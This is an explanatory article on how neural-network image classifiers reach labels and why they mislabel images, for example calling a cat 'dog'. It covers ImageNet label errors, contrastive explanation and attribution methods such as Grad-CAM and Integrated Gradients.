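# Explaining why a neural network gives a wrong label, such as "dog" for a cat

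## How an image classifier arrives at a label

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "tennis ball". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which do simple arithmetic in many layers, each computing new numbers from the output of the layer before. A network that labels a cat "dog" has run the same arithmetic as on any other picture. Explaining the mistake means finding what in the picture and the arithmetic led to the wrong label.

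Explaining a wrong label matters because the error can be the first sign of a wider fault. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) mentions skin-lesion detectors that turned out to depend on visual artefacts in the photographs. The paper treats a classifier as two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder comprises all the layers that turn the image into features, which are numbers that each encode some property of the input. The head is the last layer, and it turns the features into one score per class.

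### The encoder

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. If the cat moves slightly to the left, nearly all of these numbers change, although the right label stays the same. The encoder has to replace them with numbers that vary less under such changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, measured how far one encoder does this by shifting, rotating and rescaling five images in small steps and comparing the network's activations (the numbers its units output for a given image) with those for the originals. Small changes to the picture had a large effect on the first layer and a much weaker one on the top feature layer.

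Their network was a convolutional neural network, or CNN, the design that dominated image recognition through the 2010s. Its first layer slides 96 filters across the image, each a grid of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a dark-to-light edge at a certain angle. The network then sets negative sums to zero and keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. This leaves 96 maps, each showing where one pattern occurs. The second layer slides its own filters over those maps, so it responds to arrangements of edges, and the third layer responds to arrangements of those.

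To see what the deeper layers respond to, Zeiler and Fergus collected the image patches that activated a given unit most strongly and projected the activations back into pixels. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses, such as dogs and keyboards. The top patches for one layer 5 unit seemed to have little in common, but the projection showed that the unit responded to the grass behind the objects. An encoder trained to name objects therefore also computes features of their surroundings.

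Other work on CNNs is consistent with this. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) follows a photograph of a tabby cat through GoogLeNet, another CNN. The first layer applied simple filters such as edge detectors. Only a few channels were active in the last convolutional layer, which suggests that its units are highly specialised. *Zoom In*, an article in the online journal Distill, traces the connections within a network and describes a dog-head detector that the network builds from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

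Many newer classifiers use a different encoder, the vision transformer, which Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, describe as a standard backbone for visual recognition. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, set out how it works:

1. The network cuts the image into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 gives 196 of them.
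2. It turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 long in the smallest model of the paper) and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position.
3. It puts one extra vector, the class token, in front of the sequence. This one corresponds to no patch.
4. The sequence passes through 12 to 32 layers. In each, an operation called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, and a small network then processes each vector separately.
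5. The class token's final state serves as the representation of the whole image, and the head reads only that.

A convolutional filter covers a small window, so a CNN needs several layers before an ear and a tail can affect the same unit. A vision transformer uses self-attention, which can combine information from opposite corners of the picture in the first layer, but it has to learn almost all spatial relations from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, without strong regularisation, their transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable CNNs when trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 14 to 300 million training images, the transformers matched or beat the CNNs.

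Features still appear in a similar order. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes about 6,600 hand-annotated features from all layers of three vision transformers. Features for colours and lines dominate the early layers, while features for objects and their parts appear later. One first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies inside a single patch. A feature in a later layer responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal, presumably including both cats and dogs.

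The usual summary, that a network detects edges, then parts, then objects, fits the early and late layers better than the middle ones. Raters in the same study found middle-layer features harder to interpret than early or late ones, because many of them responded to things like the gap between two objects. The last layers don't always represent only objects, either. In a large vision transformer trained with text, *VisualScratchpad* (2026) finds object-level features in the middle layers and whole-scene features in the deepest ones.

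### The head

By the time the image reaches the head, it has become a list of feature activations. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, give the computation for a common type of CNN. The network first pools each map of the last convolutional layer into one number, which reflects how strongly a pattern occurs anywhere in the picture. Call these numbers f₁, f₂ and so on. For every class c the head holds one weight per feature, and the score of the class is the weighted sum

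logit(c) = w(c,1) · f₁ + w(c,2) · f₂ + w(c,3) · f₃ + …

This raw score is the logit. A feature with a positive weight raises the class's score, and one with a negative weight lowers it. Heads often also add a constant to each sum, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it made little or no difference to accuracy.

Logits can take any value, including negative ones. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

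P(c) = exp(logit(c)) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

The network's final outputs are positive probabilities that add up to one whatever the picture shows, and the network returns the class with the highest probability. A network with only the labels "cat" and "dog" will therefore split all the probability between them, even for a photograph of a teapot.

The label is the class with the highest score, but other classes may also have had plenty of support in the image. For example, Zeiler and Fergus's network labelled a photograph of a dog with a ball "pomeranian". When they covered the dog's face with a grey square and left the ball visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

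Explaining why a network labels a cat "dog" means comparing its scores for those two classes. The margin is the logit of the wrong label minus the logit of the right one, so it is positive whenever the network scores the wrong label higher. Under softmax, P(dog) divided by P(cat) equals e to the power of the margin, however many other classes there are.

### Where the weights come from

A network gets its weights from supervised training, in which engineers give it a large set of photographs, each with its correct label. For every photograph, the network computes its probabilities and a loss function scores them. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Backpropagation then computes, for each weight in the head and the encoder, whether a small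 increase would raise or lower the loss, and the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Zeiler and Fergus trained a network this way on ImageNet, in batches of 128 pictures. Going through the whole set 70 times took about twelve days on one graphics processor. The lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper ones took 40 to 50. Järve and colleagues found that in vision transformers, the layer where a feature is easiest to detect can change during training, mostly early on. The loss function doesn't measure which property of the image produced the right answer.

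Some models learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best known, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs and adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own text, and away from those of the other texts in the batch. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, and is the sum of the products of their matching entries after both vectors are scaled to length one.

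To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a dog." CLIP encodes the sentences, computes the similarity of each to the image, multiplies the similarities by a constant learned in training, and applies softmax. Radford and colleagues point out that this is again a linear head, with class weights that the text encoder generates from the sentences. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the CNN ResNet-50, without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 had used.

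The wording of the class names can also cause a wrong label. Radford and colleagues cite the class "boxer" in a dataset of pets, where it means a breed of dog. Without context, a text encoder could just as easily encode it as an athlete. Putting the bare class names into the template "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%. The images and the image encoder stayed the same, so the change in wording alone changed some of the labels.

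### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and a real network has far more features and classes. Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a sofa, and the encoder outputs three features, which we can call "striped fur", "wrinkled muzzle" and "sofa". The head has two output classes.

| Feature | Activation | "Cat" weight | Adds to "cat" | "Dog" weight | Adds to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
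| Striped fur | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.00 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Wrinkled muzzle | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 1.8 | 2.70 |
| Sofa | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Logit | | | 2.45 | | 4.00 |

The margin is 4.00 − 2.45 = 1.55, so the label is "dog". Since e to the power of 4.00 is about 54.6 and e to the power of 2.45 is about 11.6, the probability of "dog" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 11.6), or about 0.82, and the probability of "cat" is about 0.18.

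Adding a third class, "fox", with a logit of 3.00 would lower the probability of "dog" to 0.63 and that of "cat" to 0.13. The margin between the "dog" and "cat" logits would still be 1.55, so "dog" would still be 4.7 times as probable as "cat". The margin is therefore a better quantity to explain than the probability, which also depends on the other classes.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

The table explains the label poorly, even though it contains everything needed to calculate it. At realistic sizes, such a table hardly helps people even to predict what the network will do. Wong and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 whose head uses 2,048 features for each class. They showed people pictures illustrating five of the features the head used for a class, along with the weights, but did not name the class. They then asked which of three photographs the network would score highest for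 that class. People chose correctly 35.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With a sparse head that used only 20 to 30 features per class, the figure rose to 63%.

Participants saw only five of the 2,048 features, which partly explains the first result. But a better selection would not have solved the problem for the original head. When only the ten largest weights per class were kept, its accuracy fell from 74% to 58%, while the sparse head lost less than three points. An ordinary head spreads the evidence over very many small terms, so a short extract from the table cannot represent all of it.

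The example supplies the feature names in the table's first column. A real network has only index numbers, so somebody has to work out what feature 1,137 represents. Looking at what activates it is not enough. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss an old puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor: if an internal state occurs when a dog is present, and also when a horse stands in bad light, why does it represent a dog rather than "a dog or a badly lit horse"? The "wrinkled muzzle" feature raises the same question, since it responded to a cat.

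The table also doesn't show why the feature responded. The head receives only the feature's activation, 1.5. The cause lies somewhere in the encoder and the photograph, perhaps a shadow across the cat's face or a fold in a cushion. Wong and colleagues could correct over 30% of the sparse head's misclassifications on ImageNet by setting just one feature to zero in each case. This identified the feature behind each of those errors, but they still had to investigate what in the picture had activated it.

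Because of the weights, the sofa in the example adds 0.90 to the score for "dog" and only 0.20 to the score for "cat", even though a sofa is not part of a dog. The weights came from training, and the table does not show which images produced them.

Other questions concern the error as a whole. Was "dog" a mistake at all, if the image also showed a dog? Which parts of the image favored "dog" over "cat", rather than supporting both? Did the encoder represent the animal as a dog, or did it represent a cat well enough, which the head then misclassified? Would the label change if only the muzzle feature changed, and what is the smallest change that would have made the label "cat"? Through which layers did the evidence for the wrong label build up? How could anyone check that the answers to these questions are true of this network and don't just sound right?

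## What counts as a misclassification

A label is right or wrong only relative to a standard, which is a rule that specifies the acceptable labels for each image. People judge image classifiers by at least three standards, often without saying which: the label stored in the dataset, the task the builders had in mind, and what careful people would say about the picture. These standards can disagree, so the label "dog" can be wrong by one and right by another for the same image.

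### The stored label, the task and careful people

The stored label is the easiest standard to apply, because it allows exactly one answer per image and a program can check it. The usual accuracy figures for ImageNet rely on it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how these labels were made. ImageNet's makers collected pictures from the web and gave them provisional labels based on the accompanying text. Crowd workers then only had to confirm that an object of that class was present, not whether another class fitted better. The label therefore typically depends on the search query that found the picture, as *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) points out, and often doesn't name the most prominent object.

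Stored labels can contradict each other. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found in *When does dough become a bagel?* that 797 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, have an exact copy in the training set under a different label. A network that had memorised its training labels perfectly would get all 797 wrong.

The intended task depends on what people want the labels for. An animal shelter that sorts photographs into cats and dogs doesn't care whether a network confuses two breeds of terrier, but ImageNet's accuracy figures count this as an error. ImageNet has no "cat" or "dog" class, only narrower ones such as "tabby", "Persian cat" and many dog breeds, so a real case of a cat labelled as a dog might be a tiger cat labelled "boxer". Stored labels can also fail to match the intended meaning of a class. WordNet, the lexical database that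 ImageNet's classes come from, defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the images in that class show ordinary sunglasses, which also have a separate class.

Finding out how careful people would label an image takes more work. Vasudevan and colleagues had five reviewers look through other images of a class to decide what belonged in it, and discuss every case they disagreed on. One image showed a yellow car with no other obvious markings. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, found photographs of the same model of taxi there, and accepted the label "taxi".

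Even careful people disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues compared earlier attempts to correct ImageNet's labels. They found that 57% of the validation images had been checked by more than one study, but all the studies agreed on only 33% of the full set. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators looked again at images where the label from OpenAI's GPT-4o had differed from theirs. In about half of the single-label cases, they adopted the model's label or added it to their own.

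Some images have no acceptable label because they contain nothing from any class on the list. The same paper counted every answer on such images as correct, while Volkov and colleagues left these images out of the score.

A network would be wrong by its own standard if it encoded the image as a cat but returned "dog". Whether this happens is a separate question, and answering it first requires a definition of representation.

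### How many errors hold up

Several groups have checked how many of ImageNet's apparent errors are real. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in the validation set. Their software compared each stored label with a trained network's probabilities and flagged 5,440 images. Five crowd workers viewed each one and said whether it showed the stored class, the class the software suggested, both or neither. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three workers chose the stored class alone. A majority chose the suggested class for 1,428 of these, both classes for 597 and neither for 293. The other 598 had no majority. Nobody checked the images the software hadn't flagged, so the true share of wrong labels could be higher.

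Vasudevan and colleagues tested a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 validation images for which experts had already recorded every label they considered acceptable. Judged against those labels, 676 of the network's answers seemed wrong. A panel reviewed them and decided that in 298 cases the answer was correct or unclear, or the recorded label was at fault. The recorded labels had therefore made the network look worse than it was, but 378 mistakes remained. About 40% of these were "major", meaning that a person who understands the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong.

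In the most recent audit, by Volkov and colleagues, seven trained annotators drew boxes around the objects in all 50,000 images of the validation set and named them. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. Of the mislabeled images, 2,763 have one valid label that differs from the stored label, 1,387 have several valid labels that don't include the stored label, and 1,886 show no ImageNet class.

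A third of the images had more than one valid label, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier studies. The difference comes partly from the instructions. The annotators at first tried to label every visible object, including some only a few dozen pixels wide, and later labeled only those that a viewer notices immediately. They also saw suggestions from AI models, which may have influenced them. A second round of checks is still under way.

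The new labels raise accuracy far more for some models than for others. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, rises from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet itself, stays at about 91%. On the 2,763 images whose single valid label differs from the original, EVA-02 gives the new label only 36% of the time. Northcutt and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern. On mislabelled images, larger networks matched the wrong stored labels more often than smaller ones did, and matched the corrected labels less often. A network can apparently learn a dataset's systematic mistakes, so an answer that counts as correct may need explaining too.

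### Seven events with one description

The sentence "the model called a cat a dog" can describe at least seven different events.

| What happened | What an explanation has to account for |
|---|---|
| The picture shows a dog, but the dataset has it as "cat" | How the wrong label got into the dataset |
| The picture shows both animals | Why the evidence for the dog outweighed the evidence for the cat |
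| The stored class and the predicted class overlap | How their definitions overlap, and what tips the network towards one |
| The cat looks like a dog | Which visible differences the network failed to encode or gave too little weight |
| The cat appears in an unusual pose or from an unusual angle | Which usual cat features are missing, and what produced the score for "dog" |
| The background is typical of dog pictures | Why the background raises the score for "dog", and whether the label changes without it |
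| Someone altered the picture to change the label | What the alteration did to the features, given that the original got the right label |

ImageNet's cat classes overlap with each other, unlike cats and dogs. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, which also describes many tabbies. The images in the "tiger cat" class include tabbies, wild cats from the Americas and tigers. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, on the class's training images, it labelled 57% of them "tabby", 24% "tiger" and only 7% "tiger cat". The network's features can't explain these disagreements without the class definitions. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reviewed ImageNet's 269 wild-animal classes with the help of ecologists and found that 11.9% of them also overlapped with other classes.

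The panel of Vasudevan and colleagues sorted 378 mistakes in a similar way. About 64% were confusions between similar classes. Another 14% involved an object that isn't on ImageNet's list but resembles one that is, such as a chinchilla labelled "hamster". The panel attributed 14% to misleading cues, usually in the surroundings, and 8% to unusual examples of a class. Even the most commonly confused pairs of classes accounted for only five mistakes each, so fixing a few pairs would leave most of the mistakes in place.

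In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) automated this sorting to compare 962 networks. Their program checks causes from least to most severe, starting with overlapping classes and missing labels, then similar classes and finally misleading cues, and stops at the first that fits. Missing labels alone accounted for up to 60% of a network's mismatches with the stored label.

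Of the 378 mistakes the panel classified, the program found no cause for 62 and agreed with the panel on 73% of the rest. Most of the agreement was on mistakes involving similar classes. Of the 52 mistakes the panel attributed to misleading cues, the program put only 7 in that category. It uses the category when the predicted class often appears in photographs with a class that is present in the image. How often two classes appear together in photographs in general doesn't show whether the network used the surroundings in a particular photograph.

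Human reviewers usually don't test what caused an error. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, sorted misclassified ImageNet pictures by inspecting them. In one random sample of 200, they attributed 112 errors to similar appearance, 44 to the network using only part of the object, 20 to the network naming another object in the picture, 18 to learned correlations and 6 to wrong labels in the dataset. Judgements like these are hypotheses, and confirming them takes an experiment on the network.

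### Similar animals or misleading surroundings

Bennett and Min (2020) made an early attempt to tell two of these causes apart in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that do include "cat" and "dog". The best of the six CNNs they trained reached 93.3% accuracy. Mistakes in the dataset's labels can explain few of the remaining errors, since Northcutt and colleagues confirmed only 54 such mistakes among the 10,000 test images.

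Bennett and Min calculated what share of each class's misclassified images received each of the other labels. All six networks labeled at least 30% of their misclassified cats "dog" and at least 30% of their misclassified dogs "cat". Misclassified frogs were labeled "cat" far more often than misclassified cats were labeled "frog". Bennett and Min proposed that two-way confusions come from similar shapes, and one-way confusions from interference by irrelevant parts of the image.

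One test of the interference hypothesis used two photographs of ships that one network had labelled "plane". A saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the output, highlighted mostly the background. Blacking out boxes around the highest-scoring background pixels changed the label to "ship" in both cases. This is evidence that the background affected the label in those two pictures.

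The claim about cats and dogs has less support. It rests on the two-way pattern and on the animals' resemblance to a human eye. Shared backgrounds could produce the same pattern, since people photograph both animals on sofas and lawns. The networks' scores for the two supposed kinds of error also did not differ significantly.

In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) treat the head's weights for each class as a template of that class and compute the cosine similarity between every two templates. They then check whether the network confuses the classes with the most similar templates on test images. To measure how specific the similarities are, they find the closest common ancestor of each two linked classes in WordNet's hierarchy, where "entity" is at level 1 and "golden retriever" at level 18. The average level of these ancestors over all linked pairs is the network's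 Similarity Depth.

Across eight networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, this average was mostly between 7 and 8. Networks with a higher average tended to make more mistakes that template similarity could explain, but eight networks is a small sample for judging such a trend. The paper also lists identical depths for a ResNet and a vision transformer in all five settings, which may be a copying error.

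Template similarity doesn't explain why two classes are similar. In one network, the templates for "coral reef" and "rock beauty", a reef fish, were similar, probably because the two appear in the same photographs. Template similarity also describes whole classes rather than the one picture that got the wrong label. In the worked example with invented numbers, the "cat" and "dog" weights have a cosine similarity of about −0.13, so the templates are not similar, but the cat still gets the label "dog" because the "wrinkled muzzle" feature is active in that photograph.

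### A cat and a dog under one label

Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a sofa and a dog on the floor. If the dataset labels it "cat" and the network answers "dog", the answer counts as an error. Annotators following the rules of Volkov and colleagues would record both animals, so "dog" would be correct.

Whether "dog" is an error for a picture of a cat and a dog depends on the intended task. If the task is to name an animal in the picture, "dog" is a fine answer. If the task is to name the main animal, someone has to decide which animal that is. Volkov and colleagues mark an object as dominant if a viewer notices it at once, and they allow several dominant objects in one image, or none. If the task is to find every photograph of a cat, "dog" is an error because the results will omit this picture. A network that returns one label per picture is poorly suited to that task.

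If an image contains both a cat and a dog, a network that answers "dog" may have recognized both animals and scored the dog higher, rather than mistaken the cat for a dog. An object's size only roughly predicts whether the network will name it. In images with several valid labels, EVA-02 named the largest object 59% of the time and the second largest 33% of the time.

If a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, cropping it to show only the cat helps determine which animal led the network to answer "dog". If the network now returns "cat", its original answer probably came from the dog. If it still returns "dog", it may be confusing this cat with a dog, and the original answer may have been acceptable only because a dog was also in the photograph. The second result is weaker evidence because cropping itself causes errors. When Volkov and colleagues cropped images so that each contained exactly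 one annotated object, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 78%.

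## Evidence in the image for "dog" rather than "cat"

When a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog", people can ask why it gave the label "dog", or why it gave "dog" rather than "cat". The first answer covers everything that raised the score for "dog", while the second covers only what raised that score above the score for "cat". Fur, four legs and a living room in the background are evidence for either animal, so they belong only in the first answer.

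### Facts and foils

The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, imagines a car that belches black smoke. A full list of the causes wouldn't help the owner much, since many of them are also needed for the car to run. The owner can find the fault by asking why the car smokes rather than running normally. Philosophers call what happened (the smoke) the fact and the alternative (running normally) the foil.

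*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes Lipton's Difference Condition, under which an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Lipton's example is the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains this if Oxford sent none. If both universities had invited him, the Monash invitation would still be a cause of his going there, but it wouldn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

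Miller (2017) brought this idea to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. He considers a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. To explain why it labelled one "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs, without mentioning its wings or eyes. Miller also warns that people often leave the foil unsaid. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is also a reason to turn on the air conditioning.

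Not everyone accepts that all explanations are contrastive. Miller cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people sometimes ask a plain "why?" because they want the whole causal chain, usually out of curiosity. Others hold that a contrastive explanation consists at least partly of ordinary explanations of single events. An image classifier fits this view, since the margin is one logit minus another, and anyone with a full account of both scores can work out the contrast. But Miller objects that two complete explanations leave out the useful step of finding the difference between them.

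### The contribution table

In the worked example of the cat on the sofa, subtracting each feature's contribution to "cat" from its contribution to "dog" shows how much of the 1.55 margin comes from that feature.

| Feature | Adds to "dog" | Adds to "cat" | Adds to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped fur | +0.40 | +3.00 | −2.60 |
| Wrinkled muzzle | +2.70 | −0.75 | +3.45 |
| Sofa | +0.90 | +0.20 | +0.70 |
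| Total | 4.00 | 2.45 | 1.55 |

The striped fur adds to the score for "dog", but it adds far more to the score for "cat", so it counts against "dog rather than cat". An explanation of the "dog" logit alone would list the fur as weak evidence for the error, even though it is the only one of the three features that moved the network towards the right answer.

Lipton leaves open how to treat several differences that have opposite effects, as the fur and the muzzle do here. In a linear head, their contributions to the margin add up. Signed amounts are clearer than percentages here, because the muzzle alone accounts for 223% of the margin.

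The logit for "dog" is also a poor thing to explain because softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit goes up or down by the same amount. If we lower the fur's weight by 0.5 for both classes, the fur contributes −0.60 to "dog" instead of +0.40, so it turns from evidence for a dog into evidence against one. Yet the network still gives every picture the same label with the same probability, and the fur's contribution to the margin is still −2.60. The answer to "why 'dog'?" therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers, which asking "why 'dog' rather than 'cat'?" avoids.

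Changing the foil changes the explanation. Suppose the third class, "fox", has a logit of 3.00, with 0.40 from the fur, 2.55 from the muzzle and 0.05 from the sofa. "Dog" beats "fox" by 1.00, and 0.85 of that comes from the sofa. The muzzle, which mattered most against "cat", contributes only 0.15 because foxes and dogs both have one.

The foil can also be another picture. The question is then why one object has a property when another object has a different one, which Miller lists as a separate type of question. Suppose a second photograph shows the same cat on the same sofa, but the muzzle feature has an activation of 0.5 instead of 1.5. The margin is now −0.75 and the label is "cat". The whole difference of 2.30 between the two margins comes from the muzzle. The sofa is evidence for "dog" in both photographs, so it can't explain why only one was mislabelled.

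### From features to pixels

The table begins with features that the encoder has already computed. Researchers use attribution methods to find out which parts of the photograph mattered. These methods score every pixel or region for its contribution to an output S, which can be the "dog" logit or, as discussed later, the margin.

**Occlusion** is the most direct method. A program covers one part of the image with a grey square, runs the network again and records how far S falls, then repeats this with the square in other positions. Zeiler and Fergus did this with the pomeranian and its tennis ball. With a 32-by-32-pixel square moved 16 pixels at a time, a 224-by-224 image takes 169 runs. Occlusion can miss evidence that occurs twice. If either of two ears is enough to produce the full score, covering one ear doesn't lower S, so both ears have a measured effect of zero.

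*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines the **gradient** map as ∂S/∂x. For each input number, the map shows how fast S would change if that number changed very slightly. Backpropagation computes all 150,000 values in only one backward pass, with the weights held fixed. A common way to draw the map is to take the largest absolute value among the three colours of each pixel.

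A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to an input, so it can be zero even when the input is important. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 0.5, then stay flat. When the input is 1, the gradient is zero, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the score to 0.

**Integrated Gradients** deals with this by adding up gradients along a path. It starts from a baseline image b, often plain black, and fades the photograph x in from there:

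IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂S(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The network's input is the baseline at α = 0 and the photograph at α = 1. The integral is the average gradient for pixel value i along the path between them, and the factor in front is the change in that value from the baseline to the photograph. In the flat-score example, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 1 and the input gets a score of 1. The scores of all pixels add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness.

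The result depends on the baseline b. If b is black, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every black pixel in the photograph, so the method gives these pixels a score of zero. For a black cat, this would remove most of the animal from the map.

**Grad-CAM** works on the maps of a CNN's last convolutional layer, here called A₁, A₂ and so on. It first computes a weight for every map and then adds the weighted maps together:

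a(k) = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂S / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, a(1) · A₁(i, j) + a(2) · A₂(i, j) + …)

The program then stretches the result to the size of the photograph. These layers often have only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 positions, so Grad-CAM can pick out a cat's head but can hardly pick out a whisker. The max(0, …) step also removes every region that counts against the class.

**LIME** and **SHAP** hide many parts of the image at once. LIME divides the picture into patches, hides random selections of them and records S each time. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with one weight per patch, and these weights are the attribution. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A patch's value is the average rise in S when it is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the patches one at a time to an empty picture. In the example of the two ears, whichever ear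 is added first produces the full rise in S. Each ear comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half. The number of combinations doubles with every extra patch, so in practice programs have to sample or approximate.

### Maps for the margin

Setting S to the margin instead of the "dog" logit makes these methods contrastive. For gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and exact Shapley values, this gives the "dog" map minus the "cat" map. The Integrated Gradients scores then add up to the margin on the photograph minus the margin on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image and the network already favours "dog" on it, the map leaves out that part of the margin. With Grad-CAM, the subtraction has to come before the max(0, …) step, and showing the evidence for "cat" requires omitting that step.

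In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020), Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues take an image that the network labels P, compute the loss the network would incur if the correct label were Q, and feed the gradient of this loss into Grad-CAM. In their first example, the network correctly labels a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. For the question "why spoonbill?", ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the bird's body. For "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", the contrastive map highlights the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos.

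They also used a photograph of a dog and a cat that the network VGG-16 labelled "bull mastiff". The ordinary map highlighted the dog's face, and the contrastive map for "boxer", a similar breed, highlighted the snout. For most of ImageNet's other 999 classes, including "golf ball" and "minibus", the contrastive maps were nearly the same and again highlighted the dog's face. This fits Lipton's requirement, which Miller quotes, that fact and foil should have largely similar histories so that the differences stand out.

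Their loss isolates the contrast between "dog" and "cat" only if the network has no other labels. With just those two, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for "cat" equals the gradient of the margin multiplied by the probability of "dog". With "fox" added to the worked example, the gradient of the loss is 0.63 times the gradient of the "dog" logit, plus 0.23 times that of "fox", minus 0.87 times that of "cat". The map then shows evidence for any other label over "cat", so some of what it highlights may be evidence for "fox". Using the margin directly avoids this.

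Prabhushankar and colleagues offer only pictures as evidence, and these look convincing because a reader already knows how the two birds differ. They did not test whether altering the neck would change the scores. They also left the images unchanged, whereas counterfactual methods alter an image until the label flips. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often confuse contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and that the distinction blurs when there are only two classes.

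### An exact split of 96 real errors

Medicine has long used contrastive reasoning. In a differential diagnosis, a doctor looks for the findings that separate one disease from its nearest alternatives. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) presents a medical image classifier whose margins split in the same way, with no remainder.

The system reads all 12 layers of a vision transformer whose weights stay fixed. It learns 12 features in each layer, 144 in total. Each feature has an activation between 0 and 1 and a non-negative weight for each class, and each logit is the weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The system then sorts the features into four to six groups called axes, each with two poles that favour different sets of diagnoses. An axis's share of the margin is the evidence it adds to the predicted class minus the evidence it adds to the alternative. Apart from the constants,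 these shares add up exactly to the margin between the two logits. In a competing method that allows an unexplained remainder, that remainder made up 35% to 79% of the margin.

One of their datasets contains 17,092 images of single blood cells in eight classes. The classifier sometimes confused neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, with the immature granulocytes from which they develop. Huang and colleagues collected 96 such errors from three training runs: 70 neutrophils labelled "immature granulocyte" and 26 the other way round. One axis accounted for most of the margin in all 96 errors, averaging 58%, compared with 30% for the next axis. This axis tracks maturity. Cells from five stages of development fell along it in largely the right order, although the training labels distinguished only two.

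Nearly all of these errors involved cells close to the boundary between the two classes, where specialists also disagree. It is therefore plausible that the network placed each cell a little too early or too late in its development. But judged by what careful people would say, some of the 96 may not be clear errors.

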